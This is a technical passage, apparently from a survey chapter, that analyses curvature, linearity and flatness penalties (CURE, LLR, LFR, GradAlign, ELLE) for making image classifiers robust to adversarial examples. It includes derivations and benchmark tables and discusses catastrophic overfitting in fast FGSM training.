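This is the direction of the FGSM step, but CURE differs from training on FGSM examples. That training lowers the loss at the end of the step, which a network can achieve by bending the loss surface so that the step misses the points of high loss. CURE discourages such bending by penalising any difference between the gradients at the two ends of the step. The penalty covers only one direction per image, but an estimate of the full sum of squared eigenvalues also fell during training.

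Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied the penalty for 20 epochs to networks that had finished ordinary training, raising $h$ gradually over the first five. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. WideResNet-28×10 is much larger than ResNet-18.

| Network | Training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2 | 36.3 |
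| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Ordinary | 94.6 | 0.0 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |

"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" describes CURE as comparable to adversarial training, which is a little generous for a gap of four to seven points. On the larger network, CURE was also less accurate on clean images. On SVHN, at radius 12/255, it reached 91.1% clean and 28.4% robust accuracy, against 93% and 33% for adversarial training. The adversarial training figures come from earlier papers, so differences in training recipes may have widened or narrowed the gap.

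Gradient masking does not seem to explain the robustness. In tests that predate AutoAttack, a 100-step PGD attack reduced the larger network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%.

The saving in computation is less clear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for the penalty and about ten for a strong attack. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports about 500 seconds per epoch for both CURE and adversarial training, compared with 270 for a gradient penalty and 100 for ordinary training. Much of CURE's practical advantage may therefore come from needing only 20 epochs of fine-tuning.

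There is also some doubt about whether curvature alone did the work. The Hessian of the cross-entropy loss has two parts:

$$H = J^\top \big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big) J \;+\; (\text{a part due to curvature of the logits}),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. The first part grows with the square of the slopes in $J$, so a penalty on the curvature of the loss is partly a penalty on steep logits. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* makes a similar split and suggests it as the reason why gradient penalties reduce curvature too. In its experiments, gradient penalties and adversarial training reduced gradients the most, networks built for low curvature reduced curvature the most, and a combination achieved both. CURE's results are good evidence that a smoother loss produces robustness, but they don't isolate curvature from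 slope.

### Penalising the gap from a straight line

CURE examines one direction at one distance. Qin, Martens and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, replaced this with a search over the whole ball. For a change $\delta$, let

$$e(\delta; x) = \big|\, \ell(x + \delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x) \,\big|$$

be the gap between the actual loss and the value that the gradient at $x$ predicts. The local linearity error is its largest value in the ball:

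$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} e(\delta; x).$$

The departure from a straight line is zero if the loss is exactly linear throughout the ball. Unlike the Hessian at $x$, it also reflects curvature that begins some distance from $x$.

The local linearity error limits what an attacker can achieve, and the proof takes two lines. Add and subtract the first-order term,

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \delta^\top \nabla\ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla\ell(x)\big],$$

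and apply the triangle inequality. The bracket is at most $\gamma(\epsilon, x)$ in size, so for every $\delta$ in the ball

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

Under an L-infinity limit, the first term on the right is at most $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, which is the plain gradient penalty. That penalty leaves out the local linearity error. The inequality holds for any differentiable loss, without a quadratic approximation. However, it does not certify a network, because $\gamma$ is a maximum that a gradient search can underestimate.

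Measurements during adversarial training suggested that $\gamma$ was worth penalising. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. With one or two steps, $\gamma$ was on the order of 10, and the networks had no robust accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

Their training objective penalises both terms of the bound:

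$$\ell(x) + \lambda\, \gamma(\epsilon, x) + \mu\, \big|\delta_{\text{LLR}}^\top \nabla \ell(x)\big| ,$$

where $\delta_{\text{LLR}}$ is the change at which the gap is largest. For each batch of images, training proceeds as follows.

1. Compute the loss and the input gradient at the clean images.
2. Start from a random change $\delta$ within the ball.
3. Take a few gradient steps that increase the gap $e(\delta; x)$, projecting back into the ball after each one.
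4. With the resulting $\delta$ fixed, compute the objective and update the weights by double backpropagation.

Up to sign, the derivative of the gap with respect to $\delta$ is $\nabla\ell(x+\delta) - \nabla\ell(x)$. CURE squares and penalises this same difference of gradients, but here it guides the search for points where the loss departs from the straight line. The search must start from a random point because the gap and its derivative are both zero at $\delta = 0$, so a search that started at the image itself would never move.

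Each inner step takes about as much compute as a step of PGD, so any saving has to come from taking fewer steps. Teymourian and colleagues describe a later penalty, ELLE, that drops the search and compares the loss at three random points on a line. Qin and colleagues used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, because their method assumes a smooth loss.

### Why the linearity term is nearly enough

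The slope term guards against a loss that is steep but perfectly straight, which would have $\gamma = 0$ and still be easy to attack. With cross-entropy, this case hardly ever arises because the softmax curves steep losses, so the slope term may not be indispensable.

A two-class example shows the mechanism. Let $s$ be the margin between the two logits, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$, and let $p$ be the probability of the correct class. If a change to the input lowers the margin by $\Delta$, the loss rises by approximately

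$$(1-p)\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\Delta^2 .$$

The first term is the slope's contribution and the second is the departure from a straight line. If the departure is at most $\gamma$, then $\Delta$ is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/(p(1-p))}$ and the slope's contribution is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma(1-p)/p}$, so penalising the departure also limits the slope.

Qin and colleagues proved a version for any number of classes:

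$$|\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\big(\gamma(\epsilon, x) + |\varepsilon(\delta)|\big)} .$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\varepsilon(\delta)$ is the error of a quadratic model of the loss. The model includes the curvature from the softmax but not from the logits. If $\gamma = 0.02$, $p_y = 0.9$ and this error is negligible, the slope can add at most 0.21 to the loss.

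The bound shrinks only with the square root of $\gamma$, and it is loose when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Consistent with this, dropping the slope term reduced robust accuracy only from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10, but from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. The slope term may matter more on ImageNet because, with 1,000 classes, the correct one will often have a lower probability, although Qin and colleagues did not test this.

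### What LLR achieved in its original tests

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 with LLR, using two inner steps per batch, and compared it with a ResNet-152 trained on 30-step PGD examples. At a perturbation size of 4/255, LLR reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. Training for 110 epochs on the same hardware took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training.

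They measured these accuracies on only 1,000 images, so each robust figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but a seven-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance. They used a weaker attack than their best one, which targets every wrong class in turn and would have taken days on ImageNet.

The advantage disappeared at larger radii. At 16/255, LLR needed ten inner steps and reached 51.2% clean accuracy, compared with 64.1% for adversarial training. Robust accuracy was 6.1% for LLR and 6.3% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues suspect that this radius is too large for a fair test. In one photograph of a bobsled, for example, the attack erased the kerb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. Requiring the loss to stay close to a straight line is also a stricter constraint over a larger ball, which may be why LLR lost more clean accuracy than adversarial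 training did.

They could use their strongest attack on CIFAR-10. The table gives percent accuracy at 8/255 for a WideResNet with softplus activations, which they trained themselves with each method. TRADES is Zhang and colleagues' method of keeping predictions for nearby inputs close to each other.

| Training | Clean | Ordinary PGD, 20 steps | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.11 | 56.76 | 48.79 |
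| CURE | 84.31 | 48.56 | 45.43 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 51.63 | 49.48 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 51.13 |

Adversarial training does best under the ordinary attack but falls behind LLR under the strongest one, because its accuracy drops eight points between the two while LLR's drops three. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that adversarial training leaves some gradient masking. Their version of CURE did much better than a CURE network published by others, which kept only 37.57% accuracy under the same attack. They attribute most of the improvement in their versions of the older methods to the learning-rate schedule, so a gap of a few points between methods can reflect tuning.

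The most telling comparison limits adversarial training and LLR to two inner steps on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training produced a network with 76.6% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, while training with LLR's linearity term alone gave 90.5% clean and 44.5% robust accuracy. One step was too few for either method. When adversarial training uses a weak attack, the network can lower its training loss by bending the loss surface so that the attack fails. LLR searches for this bending directly, so even a short search helps prevent it.

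### Are networks too linear, or not linear enough?

Goodfellow and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argued that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, and that this linearity makes the networks vulnerable. One gradient step fooled the networks, and the logits followed conspicuously straight segments along the attack direction. For contrast, they tested a radial basis function network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored prototype. FGSM still fooled it on 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%.

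Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their result somewhat surprising in this light. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) criticises them for leaving the apparent contradiction unexplained. The LLR bound resolves most of it, because the two claims concern different terms in the bound. Goodfellow's argument concerns the slope, which can add up to $\epsilon\|g\|_1$ to the loss. CURE and LLR reduce the further increase caused by bending. When both contributions are small compared with the margin, an attacker gains little, and the loss is locally linear and nearly flat.

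*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) used a toy problem to show that linearity does no harm without a steep slope. The images had random noise in the left half and a right half that was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and weigh the pixels on the right about equally. Changing its answer requires turning the entire right half grey, which anybody would notice, so the classifier has no adversarial examples.

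Untrained and trained networks differ in how linear they are. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) studies networks with random weights and inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The output and the gradient norm both have roughly constant size, while for smooth activations the greatest curvature is only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A step of constant length along the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output before the gradient changes much. With 3,072 inputs, a step of length 1 is under 2% of the input's length. Bubeck and colleagues regard this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers.

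Trained networks look different. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at an image with the gradients along the path to its FGSM version. They differed by more than 250% on average, so the slope at the image was a poor guide to the slope further along. In networks trained for robustness, the path crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces over the same distance. The FGSM and PGD figures for the ordinary ResNet-18 fit both views. FGSM, which moves in a straight line, changed most of its correct answers to wrong ones, and PGD, which can follow the bends, did the same to nearly all the others.

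The loss cannot be flat everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a linear model cannot stay constant near each training point and still give different points different outputs. A robust classifier has to change its prediction somewhere between the classes, and CURE and LLR push that change away from the training images. This requires a network that can bend sharply where its prediction changes. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarially trained networks were more robust with moderately curved activation functions than with straighter or more sharply bent ones.

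## What is local flatness, and what does penalising it add?

An attacker benefits only if the loss rises, and the loss can be nonlinear without rising much. Xu and colleagues therefore asked whether a defence needs local linearity. They proposed limiting the slope of the loss everywhere in the perturbation ball, and called the method local flatness regularisation (LFR). The bound behind it is simple and sound, but the experiments are limited. They cover only MNIST and omit the comparison that would show how much it helps to search the ball for the steepest point.

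### The steepest point in the ball

For L-infinity attacks, the local flatness at $x$ is the largest L1 norm of the input gradient anywhere in the ball:

$$F(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\nabla \ell(x + \delta)\|_1 .$$

The name is misleading, because a large value means that the loss is steep somewhere near $x$. Xu and colleagues proved that for every allowed change $\delta$

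$$\ell(x + \delta) \;\le\; \ell(x) + \epsilon\, F(\epsilon, x).$$

To see why, move in a straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$. Every point $x + t\delta$ on the way, with $t$ between 0 and 1, lies in the ball. By the chain rule, the loss changes at the rate $\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x + t\delta)$ as $t$ increases, so the total change is

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \int_0^1 \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x + t\delta)\, dt .$$

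Each coordinate of $\delta$ is at most $\epsilon$ in absolute value, so the integrand is at most $\epsilon$ times the L1 norm of the gradient at that point. That norm is at most $F$, which gives the bound.

Unlike the first-order estimate, this involves no approximation, so a known value of $F$ could certify a label. A network's answer is right whenever its loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. If the clean loss is 0.05 and the radius is 0.3, any flatness below $(0.69 - 0.05)/0.3 \approx 2.1$ rules out adversarial examples in the ball. However, a certificate requires an upper bound on $F$, and LFR uses only a search, which can underestimate the maximum, as with LLR's bound. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants and demonstrates them on MNIST.

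$F$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the loss for L-infinity changes, a quantity that predates LFR. Luo and colleagues describe CLEVER, a 2018 robustness score that estimates a similar maximum by sampling gradients at random points around an image and extrapolating from the largest norms. CLEVER uses the gap between two logits rather than the loss, and it evaluates a trained network, whereas LFR penalises the maximum during training.

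A penalty applied only at the centre of the ball can miss steepness elsewhere in it. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily small loss and an arbitrarily large margin at a point, yet still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant around it. The theorem shows only that such classifiers exist, but overconfidence produces a milder version of the problem even in a linear classifier. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has a score of 5 at $x$ and weights with an L1 norm of 30. Its confidence shrinks the norm of the loss gradient at $x$ to only 0.2. Within a radius of 0.3, an attacker can lower the score by 9, to −4, where the wrong class has a probability of 98% and the gradient norm is 29.5. A penalty at this steepest point would capture nearly all of the score's steepness, which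 a penalty at $x$ would almost entirely miss.

### Comparing the penalties on one example

Take a loss that depends on a single input, and let $d$ be the change to that input, with $|d| \le 0.3$:

$$\ell(d) = c + 0.1\,d + 10\,d^2 .$$

The worst change is $d = 0.3$, which raises the loss by $0.03 + 0.90 = 0.93$. The slope is $0.1 + 20d$, so it grows from 0.1 at the centre to 6.1 at the edge.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate of the worst rise |
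|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the centre | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Linearity bound (LLR) | 0.03 + 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Flatness bound (LFR) | 0.3 × 6.1 | 1.83 |

The penalties would act on different coefficients. The gradient penalty acts only on the coefficient 0.1, and reducing that to zero would still leave a possible rise of 0.90. CURE would act only on the coefficient 10, which determines how fast the slope changes. LLR and LFR act on both. However, LFR gives the curvature twice the weight of its actual contribution to the rise, because the flatness bound multiplies the steepest slope by the whole distance, although an attacker crosses gentler slopes on the way.

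The flatness bound is sometimes the tighter of the two. Suppose instead that the slope is 1 at the centre and falls steadily to 0 at both edges. The true worst rise is then 0.15, the flatness bound is 0.30 and the linearity bound is 0.45. The linearity bound is looser because LLR's measure of departure from a straight line includes the levelling-off, even though the levelling-off makes the attack less damaging.

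A loose bound can still make a useful penalty, since the penalty weight can absorb a constant factor. But there is some evidence that looseness lowers clean accuracy. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, replaced the loss on adversarial examples with a different upper bound, which is quadratic in the change to the logits. On CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD training, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.33% to 49.91% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.53% to 80.24%. They suggest that the bound is too pessimistic once the network is fairly robust. When they moved gradually from the bound to the ordinary adversarial loss during training, the network reached 82.78% clean and 49.02% robust accuracy.

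### How LFR trains a network

Xu and colleagues add the flatness to the ordinary loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\nabla \ell(x+\delta)\|_1 \Big].$$

Training alternates between two steps.

1. With the weights fixed, search the ball around each image for the point $x'$ with the largest gradient norm.
2. With $x'$ fixed, update the weights to reduce $\ell(x) + \lambda \|\nabla \ell(x')\|_1$. This takes double backpropagation.

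If the radius is zero, the only point in the ball is $x$, and the objective becomes the plain L1 gradient penalty. By the first-order estimate, training on FGSM examples matches this case with $\lambda = \epsilon$, up to terms of order $\epsilon^2$. Xu and colleagues describe adversarial training as a special case of LFR under certain conditions, but these are restrictive. The result covers FGSM but not PGD, and the second-order terms can make up most of the damage, as in the one-dimensional example, where they account for 0.90 of the 0.93.

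Xu and colleagues do not say exactly how they carry out the search, only that attacks "such as PGD" can do it. PGD normally climbs the loss, while the objective calls for climbing the gradient norm. The direction in which the norm rises fastest depends on

$$\nabla_{x'} \|\nabla \ell(x')\|_1 = H(x')\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla \ell(x')\big),$$

so each step of a search that climbs the norm needs its own double backpropagation. In a ReLU network this search would also miss much of what it is looking for, because $H$ does not register the jumps in slope between linear pieces.

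Climbing the loss takes less computation, and it may find steep points fairly well. An attack that raises the loss makes the network less confident in the correct class, so high confidence no longer keeps the loss gradient small where the score is steep. But the search can also stop at a smooth local maximum of the loss, where the gradient is zero even though the network's answer may be wrong. Anyone reproducing LFR has to choose between the two searches, and the choice could change the results.

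### The MNIST experiment

Xu and colleagues trained a small network, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, at radius 0.3. They used 40 inner steps of size 0.01 and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.02$. The training objective would equal the proven bound at a weight of 0.3, which is 15 times as large, so training did not minimise an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

They compared LFR with standard training, adversarial training, LLR and TRADES. The table gives accuracy in percent. The MI-FGSM attack takes multiple steps with momentum, and the DDN attack adjusts the direction and length of the change to the input separately.

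| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | MI-FGSM | FGSM | DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.30 | 2.04 | 2.55 | 33.69 | 14.16 |
| Adversarial | 99.52 | 95.37 | 94.17 | 97.26 | 94.05 |
| LLR | 99.62 | 95.63 | 94.60 | 97.94 | 93.95 |
| TRADES | 99.49 | 95.71 | 94.79 | 97.54 | 95.91 |
| LFR | 99.47 | 96.82 | 96.01 | 98.14 | 96.89 |

LFR does best under every attack. Under PGD, it makes 318 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with 429 for TRADES. This 1.1-point lead is about a quarter fewer errors, but there are several reasons not to give it much weight.

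Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs. When Seck and colleagues trained MNIST networks repeatedly at the same radius, the standard deviation of their adversarial accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 points, depending on the network and the method. The comparison also probably favours LFR. Xu and colleagues tried several penalty weights for it, but for LLR they used the weights that *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* gives for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. They also gave TRADES a weight of 1, although an MNIST network trained with a weight of 6 had kept 96.07% accuracy under a similar 40-step attack.

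All four attacks in the experiment use gradients. Leaving out gradient-free attacks is a serious omission on MNIST, where they are often the most effective. AutoAttack later reduced the accuracy of a published TRADES network at this radius from 95.60% to 92.81%, a drop more than twice LFR's lead. LFR's ranking might well survive such a test, but we can't tell from these figures.

The table also has no network trained with the gradient penalty at the image alone, which is LFR with a radius of zero. Comparing against one would have shown how much the search contributes. Older results suggest that it contributes a lot on MNIST. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that a pointwise gradient penalty kept about 90% accuracy at radius 0.1, but that accuracy dropped very fast as attacks became stronger.

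A few months before LFR, Seck and colleagues tried an intermediate approach. They trained on FGSM examples and penalised the output's gradient at both the original image and its FGSM example. At radius 0.3, the penalty raised adversarial accuracy from 95.72% to 97.60% in one network and from 95.52% to 96.62% in another, but lowered it from 98.67% to 97.80% in a third. They reasoned that if the gradient is almost zero at two nearby points, the output is nearly constant between them, but it can still rise and fall along the way. Penalising the gradient's true maximum size near the image limits this variation, provided that the search finds the maximum.

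Clean accuracy barely varied between the methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much of it LFR would lose on a harder dataset. Xu and colleagues give no training times. With 40 inner steps, LFR can hardly be faster than 40-step adversarial training, and a search that climbs the gradient norm would make it considerably slower.

### Is flatness really an alternative to linearity?

Xu and colleagues conclude that flatness, rather than linearity, is critical to defence. They base this on two plots of the LFR network's loss, each covering two directions around a randomly chosen MNIST digit. The surfaces look flat but not linear, and the network is robust. They show no matching plots for LLR. At most, the plots show that a network can be robust without a perfectly linear loss near every image, and LLR doesn't require perfect linearity.

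The two properties also overlap more than this conclusion suggests. If the flatness is $F$, the loss can change by at most $\epsilon F$ within the ball, and so can the straight-line prediction from the gradient at $x$. The two can therefore differ by at most the sum of these amounts:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) \;\le\; 2\,\epsilon\, F(\epsilon, x).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the local linearity error that LLR penalises. A very flat loss is therefore always close to linear by this measure, even if a plot with a stretched vertical axis makes it look curved. A loss that is close to linear can still be steep, but LLR's slope term penalises that case. The practical question is which quantity is easier to search for and to train on, and we cannot tell that from two plots.

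Xu and colleagues also justify the L1 penalty by analogy with human vision. People recognise a cat from the cat itself, not the grass around it, so they argue that a good classifier should depend on few pixels, and an L1 penalty favours gradients with only a few large entries. They did not measure whether LFR's gradients were concentrated in this way. The choice of the L1 norm does not depend on this argument, because it follows directly from the L-infinity limit on the attacker.

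The claim by You and Lee that L-infinity robustness covers all other norms holds at equal $\epsilon$, the only case they compare, because an L-infinity ball contains the L2 ball of the same radius. But researchers seldom use equal radii. The common L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 is about 16 times the L-infinity radius of 8/255. It allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 0.5, which is far outside the L-infinity ball.

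### Evidence from harder datasets

There appears to be no published test of LFR on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so the evidence there is indirect. On ImageNet at 4/255, the pointwise penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came within 4.5 points of adversarial training without searching the ball. The gap grew with the radius but stayed below ten points. If LFR can at best roughly match adversarial training, a search can add little at small radii in networks with smooth activations. It could add more at large radii, where the gradient at the image is a worse guide to the rest of the ball.

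In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how much the outputs of differently trained networks varied around images from several datasets. Adversarial training, TRADES and a related method that uses unlabelled images produced the smoothest networks, and these were also the most robust. This supports the idea that a robust network is flat near the data. But none of these three methods penalises the gradient, so the result does not show that penalising it directly is the best way to make a network flat.

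Later researchers have mostly used the idea in other forms. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) applies it to attacks, looking for adversarial examples around which the largest gradient is small because these are more likely to fool other networks. It describes computing that maximum as impractical. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses the idea for defence but replaces the largest gradient with a comparison of two points, penalising a network when its internal representation changes too much between an image and a sampled neighbour. This avoids the multi-step search, but the network can still be steeper in places the sampling missed.

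## Can a smoothness penalty make cheap adversarial training reliable?

CURE, LLR and LFR were attempts to replace adversarial training. Researchers have also used smoothness penalties to fix its fastest form, which trains on one-step FGSM examples. A model trained this way can lose all its robustness within a single pass through the training set, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Keeping the loss close to linear inside the perturbation ball prevents this. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, however, adding random noise to the images works about as well and takes much less time.

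### How one-step training collapses

One-step training needs one forward and backward pass to make an adversarial example and another to update the weights. Ten-step PGD training needs ten such passes to make the example and one to update the weights, so one-step training could use less than a fifth of the computation.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. At first, PGD raised the average loss by at most 5% more than FGSM did. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Clean accuracy stayed high, so anyone testing only with clean images and FGSM would have thought the network had improved.

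The loss had become strongly nonlinear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image had become almost useless as a guide to the rest of the ball.

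A network can defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Suppose the loss is $c + 4t(1-t)$ along the line from the image at $t = 0$ to the FGSM point at $t = 1$. The full FGSM step leaves the loss at $c$, but a step half as long raises it by 1. Teymourian and colleagues found a similar pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply for FGSM steps of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high for steps of 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to particular step lengths.

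Training starts well because untrained networks are nearly linear at this scale. The ResNet-18, for example, had an alignment of 0.85 before training. In a tiny network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the later collapse to a single filter that had become an edge detector and amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters that caused the collapse in deep networks.

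### Why a random start only postpones the collapse

Wong, Rice and Kolter, who named the failure, had proposed starting the FGSM step from a random point in the ball. On CIFAR-10 this raised the largest radius at which training works from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. They thought the random start helped by making the training examples more diverse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion offered a simpler explanation. At 8/255, the random start and the projection back into the ball shorten the average change to about the length of a plain FGSM step of 7/255, and the loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. They tested this by training with plain steps of 7/255 and no randomness, stopping each run before any collapse. Robust accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full-length steps. Shortening the step further does not work in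 general, because training then misses the outer part of the ball.

### Aligning the gradients

GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, keeps the full FGSM step and adds a penalty for misaligned gradients:

$$R = 1 - \cos\big(\nabla \ell(x),\, \nabla \ell(x+\eta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a random change drawn uniformly from the ball. Unlike CURE's penalty, which a network can reduce by making both gradients small, GradAlign depends only on their directions. It does not need an inner search like LLR's, but it does need double backpropagation, which makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

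The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, at the same radius as in training.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16 | 0.02 | 73.76 | 0.00 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32 | 45.10 | 72.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00 | 47.58 | 58.46 | 28.88 |
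| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15 | 48.43 | 68.65 | 9.92 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88 | 50.04 | 60.28 | 33.24 |

GradAlign matters most at 16/255, where even two-step PGD training collapsed in some runs. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign's robust accuracy is 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. Both figures are lower than those measured with PGD, but too high for the network to have collapsed.

Other smoothness penalties also work at a radius of 8/255. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added either a plain gradient penalty or CURE's penalty to FGSM training, neither network collapsed, and both came within a percentage point of GradAlign's robust accuracy. At 16/255, CURE's penalty gave 25.38% robust accuracy, while the gradient penalty averaged 13.64% and varied widely between runs.

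On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign did not improve its robust accuracy. FGSM training with a random start, which usually helps on CIFAR-10, collapsed at 6/255, though Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs.

### Testing linearity with three points

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, wanted to avoid double backpropagation. Their penalty, ELLE, picks two random points $a$ and $b$ in the ball and a random mixing weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It then compares the loss at the mixed point with the same mixture of the two losses:

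$$R = \big|\,\ell\big((1-\alpha)a + \alpha b\big) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(a) - \alpha\,\ell(b)\,\big|^2 .$$

If the loss is linear, $R$ is zero. If the loss has constant curvature $\kappa$ along the line from $a$ to $b$, the quantity inside the bars has size $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(1-\alpha)\,|\kappa|\,\|a-b\|_2^2$, so ELLE penalises curvature without computing a second derivative. The formula uses only values of the loss, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to train on it. Like Finlay and Oberman's finite difference, it should therefore suit ReLU networks.

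A variant called ELLE-A starts with a penalty weight of zero. Whenever the linearity error rises more than two standard deviations above its average so far, the weight jumps to its maximum and then decays. The next table gives Abad Rocamora and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in percent, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | Robust, 16/255 |
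|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 80.50 | 44.66 | 44.35 | 17.46 |
| ELLE | 80.13 | 42.78 | 59.73 | 18.28 |
| ELLE-A | 79.81 | 44.32 | 59.21 | 18.03 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.11 | 46.95 | 59.64 | 24.77 |

ELLE and ELLE-A needed less than half the training time of earlier linearity penalties. Their lead over GradAlign at 16/255 is doubtful, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion had measured 20.56% accuracy for GradAlign under the same attack. They more clearly trail ten-step PGD, by over six points at 16/255, though ELLE-A trails it by less than three at 8/255.

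### Can noise do the same job?

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, has no explicit penalty. It adds random noise from a ball of twice the perturbation radius, takes a full FGSM step from there and does not project the result back. Training takes about as long as FGSM training with a random start.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, developed a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time and improved performance, and then found they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise on the image. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, a 2021 study of a simple network, similarly concluded that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

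Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that N-FGSM, which relies on added noise, can collapse when the radius is large or training is long. In one of their tests at a radius of 12/255, adding ELLE to N-FGSM raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.18% to 26.35%.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tried a different kind of constraint, borrowed from methods that train networks to be easy to certify. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each pixel may take. Layer by layer, it computes a range that contains every value each unit could reach, and the final ranges give an upper bound on the loss in the whole ball. De Palma and colleagues combined this bound, $\ell_{\text{IBP}}$, with the loss on a one-step adversarial example, $\ell_{\text{adv}}$. One version, Exp-IBP, minimises

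$$\ell_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\ell_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

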